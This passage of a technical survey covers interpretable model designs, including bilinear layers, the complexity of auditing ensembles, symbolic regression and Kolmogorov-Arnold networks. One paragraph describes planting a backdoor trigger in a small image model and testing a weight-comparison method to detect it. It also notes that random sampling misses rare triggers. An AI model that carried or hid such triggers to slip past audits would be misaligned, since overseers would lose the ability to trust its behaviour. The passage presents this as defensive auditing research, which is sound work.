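Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example, yet two eigenvectors reproduced the feature's strength only moderately well (a correlation of 0.66 when it was active). For most features in three models, two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75. But in the largest model, with 335 million parameters, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59 when they trained the autoencoder 16 times longer, although the usual measures of autoencoder quality hardly changed. How readable the layer seems therefore depends on the autoencoder, a second network that people also have to trust.

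Bilinear layers reduce accuracy only slightly. On the children's stories, they were about 6% less data-efficient than SwiGLU, the gated layer in many current language models, but performed equally well for the same training time. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* (2026), Logan Riggs also replaced the attention in models of 500 million parameters, which then needed about 4% more data to match the standard version. Allowing for several caveats, he estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

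Few people use such models yet. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers remain the default in deployed systems and concludes that anyone who wants bilinear layers must train a model from scratch. It may be possible to convert a trained model instead. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the gates from a finished model of 1.1 billion parameters during brief extra training, and its loss ended up only about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its gates.

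Adding layers brings back the original difficulty. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (2025) extends the eigenvector method to stacks of bilinear layers, but tests it only on small models and predicts that interactions across many layers will be harder to interpret.

Programs can analyze deep networks better than people can. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) calculate how similar two polynomial networks are, averaged over inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Multiplying out the networks would be impossible, but their algorithm computes the exact similarity from the weights, one layer at a time. The similarity is 1 only if the two networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor.

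In one test, a one-layer bilinear model was trained to read house numbers and then given a backdoor that made it answer "9" when a small black diamond appeared in the corner. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. Each method was scored on how sharply it separated the versions before and after the change. Comparing outputs on clean images scored 0.09, the new measure scored 0.24, and the new measure restricted to the output for "9" scored 0.43. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond scored 0.62, but an auditor would need to know the trigger already to do that.

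An overseer could use this to check whether an update has changed a model in unexpected ways. The check requires an earlier version that the overseer trusts, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown more about detecting changes than about tracing them to particular components.

### How hard it is to question an assembly

An assembly is readable only if explanations of its parts combine into a correct explanation of the whole. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes this a formal requirement and adds that a good explanation should be short. Complexity theory instead addresses how much work it takes to answer a question about a model, even when every weight is visible.

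Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. For a model that approves or refuses loans, their questions are:

- **Minimum change:** can changing at most k of this applicant's answers reverse the decision?
- **Checking a reason:** do these particular answers force the decision, whatever the other answers are?
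- **Smallest reason:** is there a set of at most k answers that forces the decision?
- **Counting:** if these answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the others lead to approval?

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) ask the same questions about ensembles, in which many small models vote. The table combines both sets of results.

| Question | One decision tree | One linear model | Neural network | Ensemble of trees or of linear models |
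|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Easy | Easy | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Checking a reason | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Smallest reason | NP-complete | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting | Easy | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Easy" means that the time grows only polynomially with the size of the model. No algorithm can guarantee that for NP-complete or coNP-complete questions unless P equals NP, which very few researchers expect. The other two classes are probably even harder.

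The last two columns are identical, so by this measure, questions about an ensemble of the most readable models available are as hard to answer as questions about a neural network. Bassan and colleagues prove that questions about the ensemble remain hard even when every model in it is below a fixed size.

An ensemble of just two linear models can make the first two questions hard. Suppose each input determines whether a particular number is included in a total. One model outputs yes if the total is at least 5,000, the other outputs yes if it is at most 5,000, and the ensemble outputs yes only if both do. Each model is easy to read. But finding out whether any combination of inputs produces a yes from the ensemble requires determining whether some of the numbers add up to exactly 5,000. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete.

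GMDH-style units have the same weakness. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the quadratic xᵢ + xⱼ − 2xᵢxⱼ equals 1 if the two inputs differ and 0 if they match. If a network sums many of these units, each applied to a different pair, then deciding whether any input can push the sum above a threshold is the maximum-cut problem, which is also NP-complete. If every term involved only one input, a reader could answer the question by choosing the best value for each input separately. The problem becomes hard once terms involve pairs of inputs, and Dubey and colleagues found the best balance between accuracy and readability with these pairwise terms.

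The number of parts matters more for trees. Finding the smallest reason is hard even for one tree, but the other questions take time that grows roughly as mᵏ for k trees with m leaves each. Three trees with 100 leaves each require about a million steps, but 100 trees with eight leaves each could require 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. Constructive methods tend to do the opposite, as would most people who wanted to read the trees.

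Barceló and colleagues prove that the minimum-change question is harder for neural networks with 36 layers than for those with six, under a standard assumption and a limit on the precision of the weights.

All these results concern the worst case. They show that no method is fast for every model, but the model an auditor has may be easy. If the subset-sum example has 100 inputs and three-digit numbers, a computer can list every reachable total in about ten million steps. The problem becomes hard only when the numbers have many digits. For tree ensembles, Bassan and colleagues cite a body of work that answers such questions with general-purpose logic solvers, which often do much better than the worst case.

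The results are also weak evidence about what human readers find easy to understand. A linear model with 5,000 inputs counts as easy for three of the four questions, while a decision tree that fits on one page belongs to a class for which finding the smallest reason is NP-complete. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the right definition of interpretability. Their questions are all about single decisions, although they say the framework could cover questions about a whole model.

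Finally, an overseer may not need an exact answer. They can estimate the share of approvals to within about one percentage point by running any model, even a deep network, on 10,000 random completions of a form. But that sample would almost certainly miss a hidden trigger that only one form in a billion sets off.

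## Symbolic regression: searching for a short formula

Polynomial networks are hard to analyze because their parts interact in so many ways. Symbolic regression is meant to avoid this problem by keeping the whole model short. A program searches through complete formulas built from operations such as addition, multiplication and sine, looking for a short one that fits the data. When this works, the reader gets a line of algebra instead of a network of units. It can fail because the search misses the right formula or no short formula describes the task.

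### How PySR searches

PySR, which the astrophysicist Miles Cranmer developed, treats each formula as a tree. The formula x₁ + 2x₂ has a plus sign at the top, with x₁ on one branch and 2 × x₂ on the other, which makes five nodes. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, summarise the search roughly as follows:

1. Create several separate populations of formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas at random from one population, usually two, and compare their fitness, a mixture of accuracy and shortness. The fitter one usually wins, but not always.
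3. Copy the winner and alter the copy. A mutation changes, adds or removes a node, while a crossover swaps branches with another formula.
4. Keep or reject the altered copy, with a probability that depends on its fitness.
5. After a set number of these contests, simplify some formulas (x + x + x becomes 3x) and adjust their constants to fit the data better.
6. Move a few formulas between populations from time to time, and repeat.

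Throughout the search, PySR keeps a list of the most accurate formula it has found at each length. To recommend one of them, it gives each formula a score:

score = (ln E₁ − ln E₂) / (n₂ − n₁)

Here E₂ and n₂ are the formula's error and number of nodes, and E₁ and n₁ are those of the next shorter formula on the list. The score is high when a few extra nodes reduce the error by a large proportion.

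The table shows the end of one such list. Tan and colleagues were looking for a force that weakens with the square of the distance r between two particles. Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical parts of that distance, and m₂ is the mass of one particle. The table leaves out a constant multiplier and a small added constant.

| Nodes | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
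| 14 | m₂Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
| 20 | (m₂ + 0.06)(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0125 | 0.01 |

The 18-node formula scores best, and it has the correct form. (The power is three because one factor of r only turns Δx and Δy into a direction.) Its lead over the 16-node formula is tiny, so slightly different data could have reversed the choice.

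This rule is weaker than GMDH's external criterion in that PySR normally measures error on the data it is fitting. Its main protection against overfitting is therefore its preference for short formulas.

### The size of the search

AI Feynman, a popular set of test problems, contains 120 equations, most of them from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. The longest, written as a tree, has 40 nodes. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. III. Symbolic Regression from Analytic Neural Surrogates*, calculate that even if the shape of that tree is known, there are about 1.4 × 10³² ways to fill in its operations and variables. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need more than four quadrillion years to test them all. They also cite a 2022 proof by Virgolin and Pissis, again a worst-case result, that symbolic regression is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the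 NP-complete questions about ensembles.

Evolutionary search avoids trying every formula by improving candidates gradually, but it needs partly correct formulas to score better than wrong ones. Ibata and colleagues point out that a formula with the correct inner structure often scores no better until its constants are right too. If the answer is sin(4.6x), for instance, sin(3x) may fit no better than a constant. Greedy methods have a similar difficulty with parities.

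Their own program tries to split a problem before searching. It trains a neural network to imitate the data and then examines the network's derivatives. If a function is a sum g(x₁) + h(x₂), then

∂²f / ∂x₁∂x₂ = 0

everywhere, and similar tests reveal products and other combinations. Given data from

y = μ√(B₁² + B₂² + B₃²)

the program first separates μ from the rest. It then finds that the other three inputs matter only through the sum of their squares, which leaves two easy problems with one input each.

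The researchers also gave the program the physical units of every variable, which rule out many formulas. With this approach and the units, the program recovered all 120 equations exactly from data without noise, taking a median of six minutes on a single processor core. When the researchers added noise equal to 10% of the output's variation, it recovered between 45% and 52% of the equations, depending on how it selected the final formula.

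### Fitting the data without finding the formula

Researchers usually count a formula as accurate if it explains more than 99.9% of the variation in the test data (R² > 0.999). Exact recovery is stricter because the formula must be algebraically equivalent to the one that generated the data. According to *SysBio-SR* (2026), SRBench, the best-known benchmark, has 130 problems with known formulas and 122 without.

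*MorphingNet* (October 2026) reported accurate formulas for 96% to 97% of the 130 SRBench problems when noise was at most 1%, compared with 85% to 88% for the best earlier methods. At 10% noise, the strong methods all scored between 66% and 70%.

Recovering the exact formula is much less reliable than fitting the data. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) compared its method with PySR on 12 formulas. The two fitted the data equally often, but PySR recovered one formula exactly and MOSAIC-SR recovered nine. *Interpretable neural equation learning for high-dimensional materials data* (Jacobson, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports an R² above 0.99 on all 31 physics equations tested, but its method found the right form for only 19.

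The results also depend on the benchmark and the set-up. In *ERBench* (2026), every method except PySR, five of the six tested, recovered almost no formulas, and recovery fell as formulas gained operators. *SRCO* (2026) reran older programs on the 120 AI Feynman equations. Operon recovered 39.8% of them exactly, PySR 36.2%, and E2E, a transformer, 2.7%.

Overseers have a good reason to care about the difference. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* tested 25 methods on 12 scientific datasets, and only one method recovered a known law: Leavitt's, which relates the brightness of certain stars to how fast they pulsate. For Kepler's law of planetary motion, the closest formula that any method found was

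1.98 tanh(0.66a − 0.56) + 0.78

where a is a planet's distance from the Sun. It fits the data almost perfectly. But the tanh function levels off, so according to this formula all very distant planets take about the same time to go round the Sun. Under Kepler's law the time keeps growing, in proportion to a^1.5. Anyone who knows the shape of tanh can find this fault without collecting more data, which would be much harder with a neural network that made the same mistake.

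Accuracy and shortness also conflict. Of the 25 methods, only one ranked in the top ten for both, and the two most accurate came 20th and 24th for shortness. Most of the formulas still had fewer than 50 nodes.

With real data there may be no way to identify a single best formula. Jacobson and colleagues ran PySR several times on 96 simulated boundaries between copper crystals. The runs produced formulas with quite different mixtures of square roots, logarithms and sines, and held-out R² ranged from 0.60 to 0.93. Ibata and colleagues found five laws that predicted the rotation of galaxies equally well within the margin of error, and reported all five instead of choosing one.

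The galaxy data did show which combination of inputs mattered. On 14 held-out galaxies, a law that used only that combination was typically off by a factor of about 1.3, while a model that could use the two inputs separately was typically off by a factor of 4.5. A simple form can therefore be more accurate, as well as easier to read, when data are scarce.

Ibata and colleagues also tested a stricter selection rule, which holds back some data until the search has finished and accepts a more complicated formula only if it improves the fit to those data by too much to be luck. With this rule, the search recovered only two or three fewer of the 120 equations at each noise level than with the default rule. That seems a small loss for an auditor who wants evidence that the extra terms are real.

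### Larger searchers, small formulas

Some researchers train a transformer on millions of pairs of formulas and datasets so that it can write a formula directly for new data. *Towards Scaling Laws for Symbolic Regression* (Otte, Franke and colleagues, October 2025) was the first systematic study of what happens when such models grow. The researchers trained transformers of five sizes, from 6.5 million to 93 million parameters, on 100,000 basic formulas with at most two variables and small whole-number constants. In each test, a transformer received 64 data points and proposed 128 formulas, and the researchers kept the one that fitted best.

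The share of problems solved exactly rose from about 3% to 60% as training compute increased a thousandfold. The trend followed a power law, which predicts 80% at 3.8 × 10²¹ operations. But the test problems used the same 100,000 basic formulas as the training data, with new constants and data points, so they test how well the transformer recognises familiar types of formula more than how well it discovers new ones.

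Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, found that pre-trained models do worse on inputs outside their training range. PySR recovered just over 45% of 144 benchmark formulas whatever the input range, and all five transformer-based methods recovered fewer. One of them, NeSymReS, recovered 31% on inputs within its training range and fewer outside it. For the formula F = qE, E2E returned 0.998qE within its training range but 1.02qE + 0.014q − 0.039E outside it.

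In Otte and colleagues' study, the network that searched for formulas grew, but the formulas stayed tiny. Even if their trend continues, it only makes short formulas easier to find. It does not show that longer formulas would be readable or that short ones could do harder tasks.

### Language models that propose formulas and programs

A general-purpose language model can also guide the search. It takes a description of the variables, sometimes with earlier attempts and their scores, and writes a new formula or a short program. An ordinary program then fits the constants and scores the result. An overseer doesn't need to understand the language model, because they can check the finished formula without relying on it.

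This kind of search does very well on familiar equations. *InsightSR* (2026) recovered 95% of its Feynman problems exactly. *AutoSR* (2026) recovered three relations that 12 established systems had all missed, but did not rule out that the language model drew on memorized science. Memorization is a serious problem for the older benchmarks, since their equations appear in textbooks that language models were probably trained on.

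LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems, makes recall less useful. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) describes its two parts, one that rewrites known equations in unfamiliar forms and another that combines known scientific terms with invented ones. Scores are much lower here:

- In October 2026, *RISR* (2026) reported that when a language model searched for formulas alone, only 7.75% of its tasks passed at a tolerance of 1%, and none at 0.1%.
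- *L2G-SR* (2026), from the same month, gives results for LLM-SR, an established method, with a language model of 8 billion parameters. At a tolerance of 1%, it solved 60% of the materials science problems, 17% in chemistry, 12.5% in biology and 7% in physics.
- InsightSR, with a larger language model and a looser tolerance of 10%, solved 92%, 67%, 50% and 41% in the same four fields.

Few of these solutions have the right form. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether each proposed formula matched the true one, and the match rate was below 10% for every method.

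The largest well-known results of this kind of search are programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) presented FunSearch, in which a language model rewrites a short function, a computer runs each version, and the best versions go back to the language model for further changes. FunSearch found larger solutions to a problem in combinatorics than any known before. The researchers also noticed a symmetry when they read the code, which helped them improve the search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the idea to whole files, up to hundreds of lines long. One of its programs assigns jobs to computers in Google's data centres, and the developers mention that code is easier to interpret and debug than a neural network.

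These cases are encouraging, but neither project tested how well readers understood the programs, and the formula benchmarks don't test this either. A few hundred lines of code should be manageable for a programmer, so the programs are probably readable in practice. They are still far smaller than the 100 million lines that Segerie and Gédéon consider possible.

### Translating small networks

Another approach is to train a neural network first and then translate it. Michaud and colleagues did this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) with small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a memory made of a few numbers. To add two binary numbers digit by digit, a network only needs to remember whether to carry a one. Their program, MIPS, looks for a small set of distinct memory states and labels them with whole numbers. It then searches for a short formula that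 describes how each input changes the state, and writes the result as Python code. MIPS solved 32 of 62 such tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4, which wrote code directly, solved 30.

Tan and colleagues extended the approach to continuous quantities. Their software, SymTorch, records the inputs and outputs of any part of a network, uses PySR to find a formula that fits them, and can replace that part with the formula. SymTorch works well for physical laws when the network's design isolates the law. In their main example, a network predicts how particles accelerate. One component computes a "message" for each pair of particles, and another turns the sum of the messages into an acceleration. If each message contains only two numbers, matching the two dimensions of the simulation, the messages must be the forces, possibly stretched or rotated.

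The researchers simulated four kinds of force and, for each, searched for formulas for two message components. PySR found the right form in all eight cases when messages were limited to two numbers, but in only four when messages had 100 numbers. The two versions still predicted almost equally well. For electric charges, for example, their errors were 19.1 and 18.2. So a network can be accurate without containing a readable law in any one place, and its error isn't enough to tell whether it contains one.

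Isolating the force also makes the search much easier. If each of two nested functions has a million candidates, searching for both together means considering a trillion combinations, but searching for them separately means considering two million formulas. PySR failed to find the forces when the researchers ran it directly on the raw data.

Formulas can also be more reliable than the network they came from. Tan and colleagues trained a network on one path through the Lorenz system, a simple model of chaotic motion. On that path, the network had about half the error of the formulas that replaced its central part, but the formulas had much lower error across 200 new paths with different starting points. The formulas did not match the textbook equations, because the network had learned its own coordinates.

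Translating a network into a formula can also reveal that it has learned the wrong rule. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, who trained transformers on the motion of planets. The transformers predicted accurately, but symbolic regression on their predictions gave different force laws for different samples instead of Newton's law.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, translated a network whose inputs all had names. Douven asked 15 language models for the probability that various statements would turn out to be true, and trained a small network to combine their answers. In 50 runs of symbolic regression on the network's forecasts, eight of the 15 models appeared every time. The simplest useful formula was

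σ(Gemini Pro's probability − Claude Haiku's probability)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Douven tested it on 94 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended, using the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. The formula scored 0.243, a version of the network trained only on earlier questions scored 0.264, and the plain average of the 15 models scored 0.313. Lower is better. Up to 48 of the 94 questions were also in the data behind the formula, so its score may be slightly flattering.

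The formula is short enough for a reader to work out the range of its forecasts, which the scores don't show. The difference between two probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the formula's forecast always lies between 27% and 73%. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, which beats the network and almost matches the formula. Much of the formula's advantage over the average therefore probably comes from never making forecasts near 0% or 100%.

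Images are harder, because nobody has a short list of named inputs for them. Jacobson and colleagues tried to predict the energy stored in a deformed material from a picture of 784 pixels. PySR, working directly on the pixels, found

√x₃₂₉ + √(x₃₂₆ + x₅₇₆ + x₅₇₉) + 141.93

which uses just four pixels and has an R² of 0.43. The researchers then trained a neural network, called an encoder, to summarise the picture in a few numbers while a second network learned a formula for them. The result was

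1.213z₁² + 2.274z₁z₂ + 11.363z₂ + 158.08

with an R² of 0.94. But z₂ alone has a correlation of 0.969 with the answer, so a straight line in z₂ would explain about 94% of the variation too. The encoder had already done nearly all the work, and the encoder is the part that nobody can read. Maps of the pixels that influence z₁ and z₂ help a little, but they cover one picture at a time.

SymTorch can also fit a formula to a network's behaviour near one input, as LIME does with a weighted sum. On a dataset of Californian house prices, the formulas matched the network more closely than LIME did at all five points tested. But at three of the five, the formulas predicted the network's output worse than a constant would have.

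### Formulas inside a language model

No one designs a language model so that each part computes a single law. To see what symbolic regression could find in one anyway, Tan and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and ran PySR on its answers. The recommended formula was

x₁[1.07 + 1/(x₀ − 70.16) − ε(x₁ + 1/(sin x₁ + 0.80))] + x₀

where ε is a very small number. (This takes the final x₀ as an added term, since multiplying by it would make the totals far too large.) Plain x₀ + x₁ was on PySR's list, but the selection rule preferred the longer formula. Tan and colleagues infer that the model mostly adds correctly and makes some systematic errors.

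The formula describes only the answers, so it doesn't show how the model arrives at them. The sine might reflect something periodic inside the model, or it might just fit a few accidental mistakes. Testing the formula on new sums would help show which.

Their most ambitious experiment replaced whole layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model has 28 MLP layers, each of which takes in 1,536 numbers and returns 1,536. That is far too many for PySR, so the researchers first compressed the inputs to 32 principal components and the outputs to eight. Principal components are weighted sums chosen to preserve as much of the variation as possible. PySR then found eight formulas for each layer, one for each output component.

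The researchers measured the damage by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(next token | earlier tokens))

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. The original model's perplexity was 10.79 on held-out Wikipedia text. The table shows how much perplexity rose as the researchers replaced more layers, starting with those that mattered least. For comparison, they also compressed the inputs and outputs while keeping the original layers. In another comparison, they removed the layers.

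| Layers affected | Replaced by formulas | Compressed only | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.444 | +0.451 | +0.565 |
| 4 | +2.547 | +2.955 | +3.815 |
| 7 | +6.375 | +10.059 | +9.262 |
| 10 | +19.723 | +58.727 | +40.816 |

With one layer, the formulas raised perplexity about as much as compression alone, so Tan and colleagues conclude that compression causes most of the increase. This held for most of the 28 layers when they tested each one separately. But in the second layer, compression raised perplexity by 4.8, while the formulas raised it by almost 2,000.

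The last column makes the result look less impressive. Removing the least important layer worsens performance by only 0.565, and the formulas recover 0.121 of that, or about a fifth. Most of what the layer contributed is therefore missing from the formulas, so someone who studied all eight would learn only a small part of what it does.

The reader would not learn much about that part either. Each of the 32 inputs to the formulas is an unnamed weighted sum of 1,536 activations. As with the monitor built on anonymous activations, a reader can follow the formulas without knowing what they mean. The experiment aimed to make the model faster, not more readable, and replacing four layers increased its speed by 9.8%.

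Tan and colleagues give two reasons why larger networks are hard to translate. The number of possible formulas grows explosively with the number of inputs, and a network may spread one function across several components, leaving "opaque fragments of a larger entangled computation". Compression helps with the first problem but not the second. For the second, they recommend designing the network so that each component has to learn a distinct function, as in the particle experiment. This requires an engineer to know, before training starts, roughly which functions the network should contain.

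## Kolmogorov-Arnold networks: a learned curve on every connection

A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) learns a separate one-input curve on every connection, so its designer does not need to know in advance which functions it should contain. In 2026 two researchers built such curves into a small language model and measured every one. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether a model made of very many readable units is itself readable.

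### The theorem and an old dispute

In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold showed that a continuous function never needs to combine its inputs in any way except by addition. If F is continuous and its n inputs lie between 0 and 1, then

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σᵢ Φᵢ( Σⱼ ψᵢⱼ(xⱼ) )

where i runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and j from 1 to n. Every Φ and every ψ is a continuous function of one number. A function of two inputs therefore needs ten inner curves ψ and five outer curves Φ. Multiplication shows how this can work. Since x₁x₂ is a difference of two squares, as in the bilinear-layer example, the inner curves can be straight lines, two of the outer curves parabolas, and the other three zero.

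The theorem guarantees only that suitable curves exist. As Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symbolic—KAN*, it gives no practical way to find them, and they are not unique.

Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio argued in 1989 that the theorem was irrelevant to neural networks, because the inner curves may have to be too jagged for any practical network to learn. The outer curves also depend on F, so learning them may be as hard as learning F itself. Věra Kůrková replied in 1991, in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, that engineers only need an approximation. Smooth curves built from standard network units can provide one, though a network may need a great many of them.

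Kůrková's reply is a good defence of networks that only have to predict. For people who want to read the curves, the complaint about jaggedness still matters. Modern KANs try to avoid jagged curves by using more layers than the theorem does. Wang (2026), in *Singularity Formation*, a thesis by one of the inventors of KANs, gives the example

exp(½ sin(π(x₁² + x₂²)) + ½ sin(π(x₃² + x₄²)))

which has three stages: squares, then sines, then an exponential. A KAN with three layers learned smooth curves for it. One with two layers learned wildly oscillating curves and also had a higher error. A KAN's curves may therefore be readable only if the network has enough layers for the task, and the designer seldom knows the right number in advance.

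### From curves to a formula

Each node in a KAN layer adds up one curve per input:

yⱼ = Σᵢ φⱼᵢ(xᵢ)

The curve φⱼᵢ on the connection from input i to node j is an edge function. In the 2024 design by Liu and colleagues, it has the form

φ(x) = w₁ SiLU(x) + w₂ Σₘ cₘBₘ(x)

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)) is a fixed curve that stays near zero for very negative inputs and approaches x for large positive ones. Each Bₘ is a fixed bump over part of the input range, and the weighted sum of bumps is a spline. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and the weights cₘ. Dividing the range into G intervals gives G + 3 of the standard cubic bumps, so a finer grid allows a more detailed curve.

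Liu and colleagues also proposed a way to turn a trained KAN into a formula. One of their examples starts with data from exp(sin(πx) + y²) and goes as follows:

1. **Train.** The network has two inputs, five hidden nodes and one output, which makes 15 curves. A penalty pushes unnecessary curves towards zero.
2. **Prune.** The program deletes hidden nodes that contribute little. One node remains, with three curves that look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential.
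3. **Replace.** The user names each function by eye, or a program fits a·g(bx + c) + d to the curve for every function g in a library and picks the best match.
4. **Retrain.** Gradient descent adjusts the constants a, b, c and d until the network has almost exactly recovered the original formula.

The third step is the weakest, because different functions can look the same over a limited range. Between −1 and 1, 8 − 8cos(x/2) never differs from x² by more than 0.021, but at x = 10 the first is 5.7 and the second is 100. A program that chooses by fit alone could easily pick the wrong one, and the error would appear only on inputs outside the training range.

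### Accurate predictions from unrecognisable curves

Often the trained curves don't resemble any familiar function. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, trained a KAN with a multiplication node on y = sin(x)/x. The network predicted y accurately, but its curves were neither sin(x) nor 1/x, the obvious functions for the two branches to learn.

If one branch is multiplied by a function r(x) that is never zero, and the other is divided by r(x), their product stays the same. Training measures only the error of the product, so the simple pair of curves scores no better than the altered pair. The same can happen with sums, because a wiggle in one branch can cancel a wiggle in another.

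To measure this problem, Bagrow and Bongard define symbolic fidelity as the share of a KAN's active curves that are close to a short formula. A curve φ passes if some formula s, built from at most J functions on a chosen list, satisfies

‖φ − s‖ ≤ ε × (standard deviation of φ)

over the inputs that actually reach the curve. This is the same as requiring s to explain at least 1 − ε² of the curve's variation, which is 99% for ε = 0.1 and 99.99% for ε = 0.01. In the sin(x)/x example, the ordinary KAN had a symbolic fidelity of 0%, while their own method reached 100%.

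The score depends on which functions are on the list. It also treats each curve separately, and Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge that a network with perfect fidelity can still produce a cumbersome overall formula. A high score doesn't mean the model works, either. When they fitted 2 sin(x)cos(y) with a network too small for the task, their method left no active curves, which by convention counts as 100% fidelity even though the network had learned nothing useful.

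### Choosing symbols and size during training

The method that Bagrow and Bongard propose, S2KAN, offers every connection a menu of terms from the start. The menu includes simple functions such as x, sin(x) and 1/x, along with an ordinary spline in case none of them fits. Each term has a gate that training can close, and the training objective is

½ ln(mean squared error) + βk ln(n) / 2n

where n is the number of training records, k is roughly the number of coefficients still in use, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With 800 records and β = 1, a simple term is worth keeping only if it lowers the squared error by about 0.8%. A spline with 15 coefficients has to lower it by about 12%. This differs from GMDH's external criterion, because the error in the objective comes from the training data. Held-out records serve only to decide which stage of training to keep.

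The table gives median results on four sets of real measurements, with the ordinary KAN first and S2KAN second. A curve counts as matching a short formula if at most two functions explain 99% of its variation.

| Task | Curves in use | Variation explained on test data | Curves matching a short formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from a wing section | 30 → 26 | 91.1% → 91.2% | 39% → 84% |
| Strength of concrete | 448 → 61 | 91.5% → 89.4% | 62% → 90% |
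| Output of a power plant | 25 → 16 | 93.2% → 93.7% | 51% → 93% |
| Critical temperature of superconductors | 30 → 16 | 69.6% → 68.2% | 19% → 56% |

The simpler curves sometimes gave more plausible predictions too. Concrete normally gets stronger with age, so Bagrow and Bongard tested the models on 181 recipes, varying only the age. The ordinary KAN, despite its lower average error, predicted a noticeable loss of strength for 63.5% of the recipes, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN. An overseer who compared only the test errors would have chosen the model with the less plausible behaviour. The two models also differed in their training objectives, so the symbols may not explain the improvement.

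Even here, the name of a function can mislead a reader. In one fitted model, the branch with the largest effect of age combined a straight line in log-age with two sine or cosine terms. Over the ages in the data, this curve only rises and gradually flattens, although the sine or cosine terms suggest a strength that rises and falls over time. A reader therefore needs to know which part of a curve the model uses, as well as the formula. At greater ages, this formula could still predict falling strength.

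Simplifying the networks sometimes made them much less accurate. On ten standard test formulas, each fitted with three sizes of network, the ordinary KAN met a strict accuracy threshold in 29 of the 30 cases and S2KAN in 23. On a simulated ecosystem with chaotic population changes, S2KAN cut the coefficients from 405 to about 88, but its one-step error was five times as high, and the median model was no longer chaotic. A weaker penalty left about 178 coefficients and gave better results.

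Other methods shrink the network without choosing symbols. In their work on optimized architectures, Bagrow and Bongard found that removing connections alone usually made predictions worse, but that letting training also choose the number of layers avoided most of this loss. Using both techniques, they modelled a chaotic system from optics with 16 curves instead of 48 and no loss of accuracy. A version with extra connections between layers predicted concrete strength with 64 curves instead of 351 and a slightly lower error. They suggest that growing a small KAN might be more efficient than pruning a large one, but they have not tried it.

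Faroughi and colleagues are stricter about symbols. By the end of training, each unit in their Symbolic-KAN must use exactly one function from a library. The cost is that a unit applies this function to a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs, so the network no longer has a separate curve on every connection. It recovered y = x² almost perfectly and continued the parabola correctly beyond the training data. A harder test was

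y = sin(3x) / (1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x)

The network's error was under 1%, and its six units used sine, cosine, x² and 1/(1 + x²). These are nearly the right functions, but their arrangement in layers doesn't match the original formula.

Sovrano and colleagues, who choose each symbol by its effect on the whole network, tested their methods on ten physics formulas with a library of 25 functions. The best method on each formula cut the median error by 13.6% to 99.8% compared with matching each curve in isolation. On three of the ten, however, the best method still matched curves in isolation and started from a KAN with a different kind of bump. Choosing in context is also slow, because converting one curve means trying every function in the library for 100 training steps each, or about 2,500 steps in total.

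All these networks are small. The largest in the table began with 448 curves, and most of the others had fewer than 50.

### Every curve in a small language model

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) studied a network about 2,000 times larger. Their model is a transformer with six layers and about 10 million parameters, trained on 60,000 short conversations in which the assistant has the personality of a fish. They replaced each MLP block, which normally has two tables of weights, with a single KAN layer with 384 inputs and 384 outputs. That makes 147,456 curves per layer and 884,736 altogether. The splines are coarse, with only two intervals each.

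They reconstructed every curve at 200 points and measured its shape. Only 0.4% of the curves were effectively inactive, and 87.8% were clearly nonlinear. The second figure reflects the model's design rather than what it learned, because 88.7% of the curves were nonlinear in an untrained model of the same design with random coefficients.

For a similar reason, four basic shapes, mixed in different proportions, accounted for 99.9% of the variation among the curves in each layer. With two intervals, every curve is a mixture of the same six functions, five bumps and SiLU, so the curves can't vary much. Alves and Vicente found the same 99.9% in untrained models and conclude that it is not evidence of learning.

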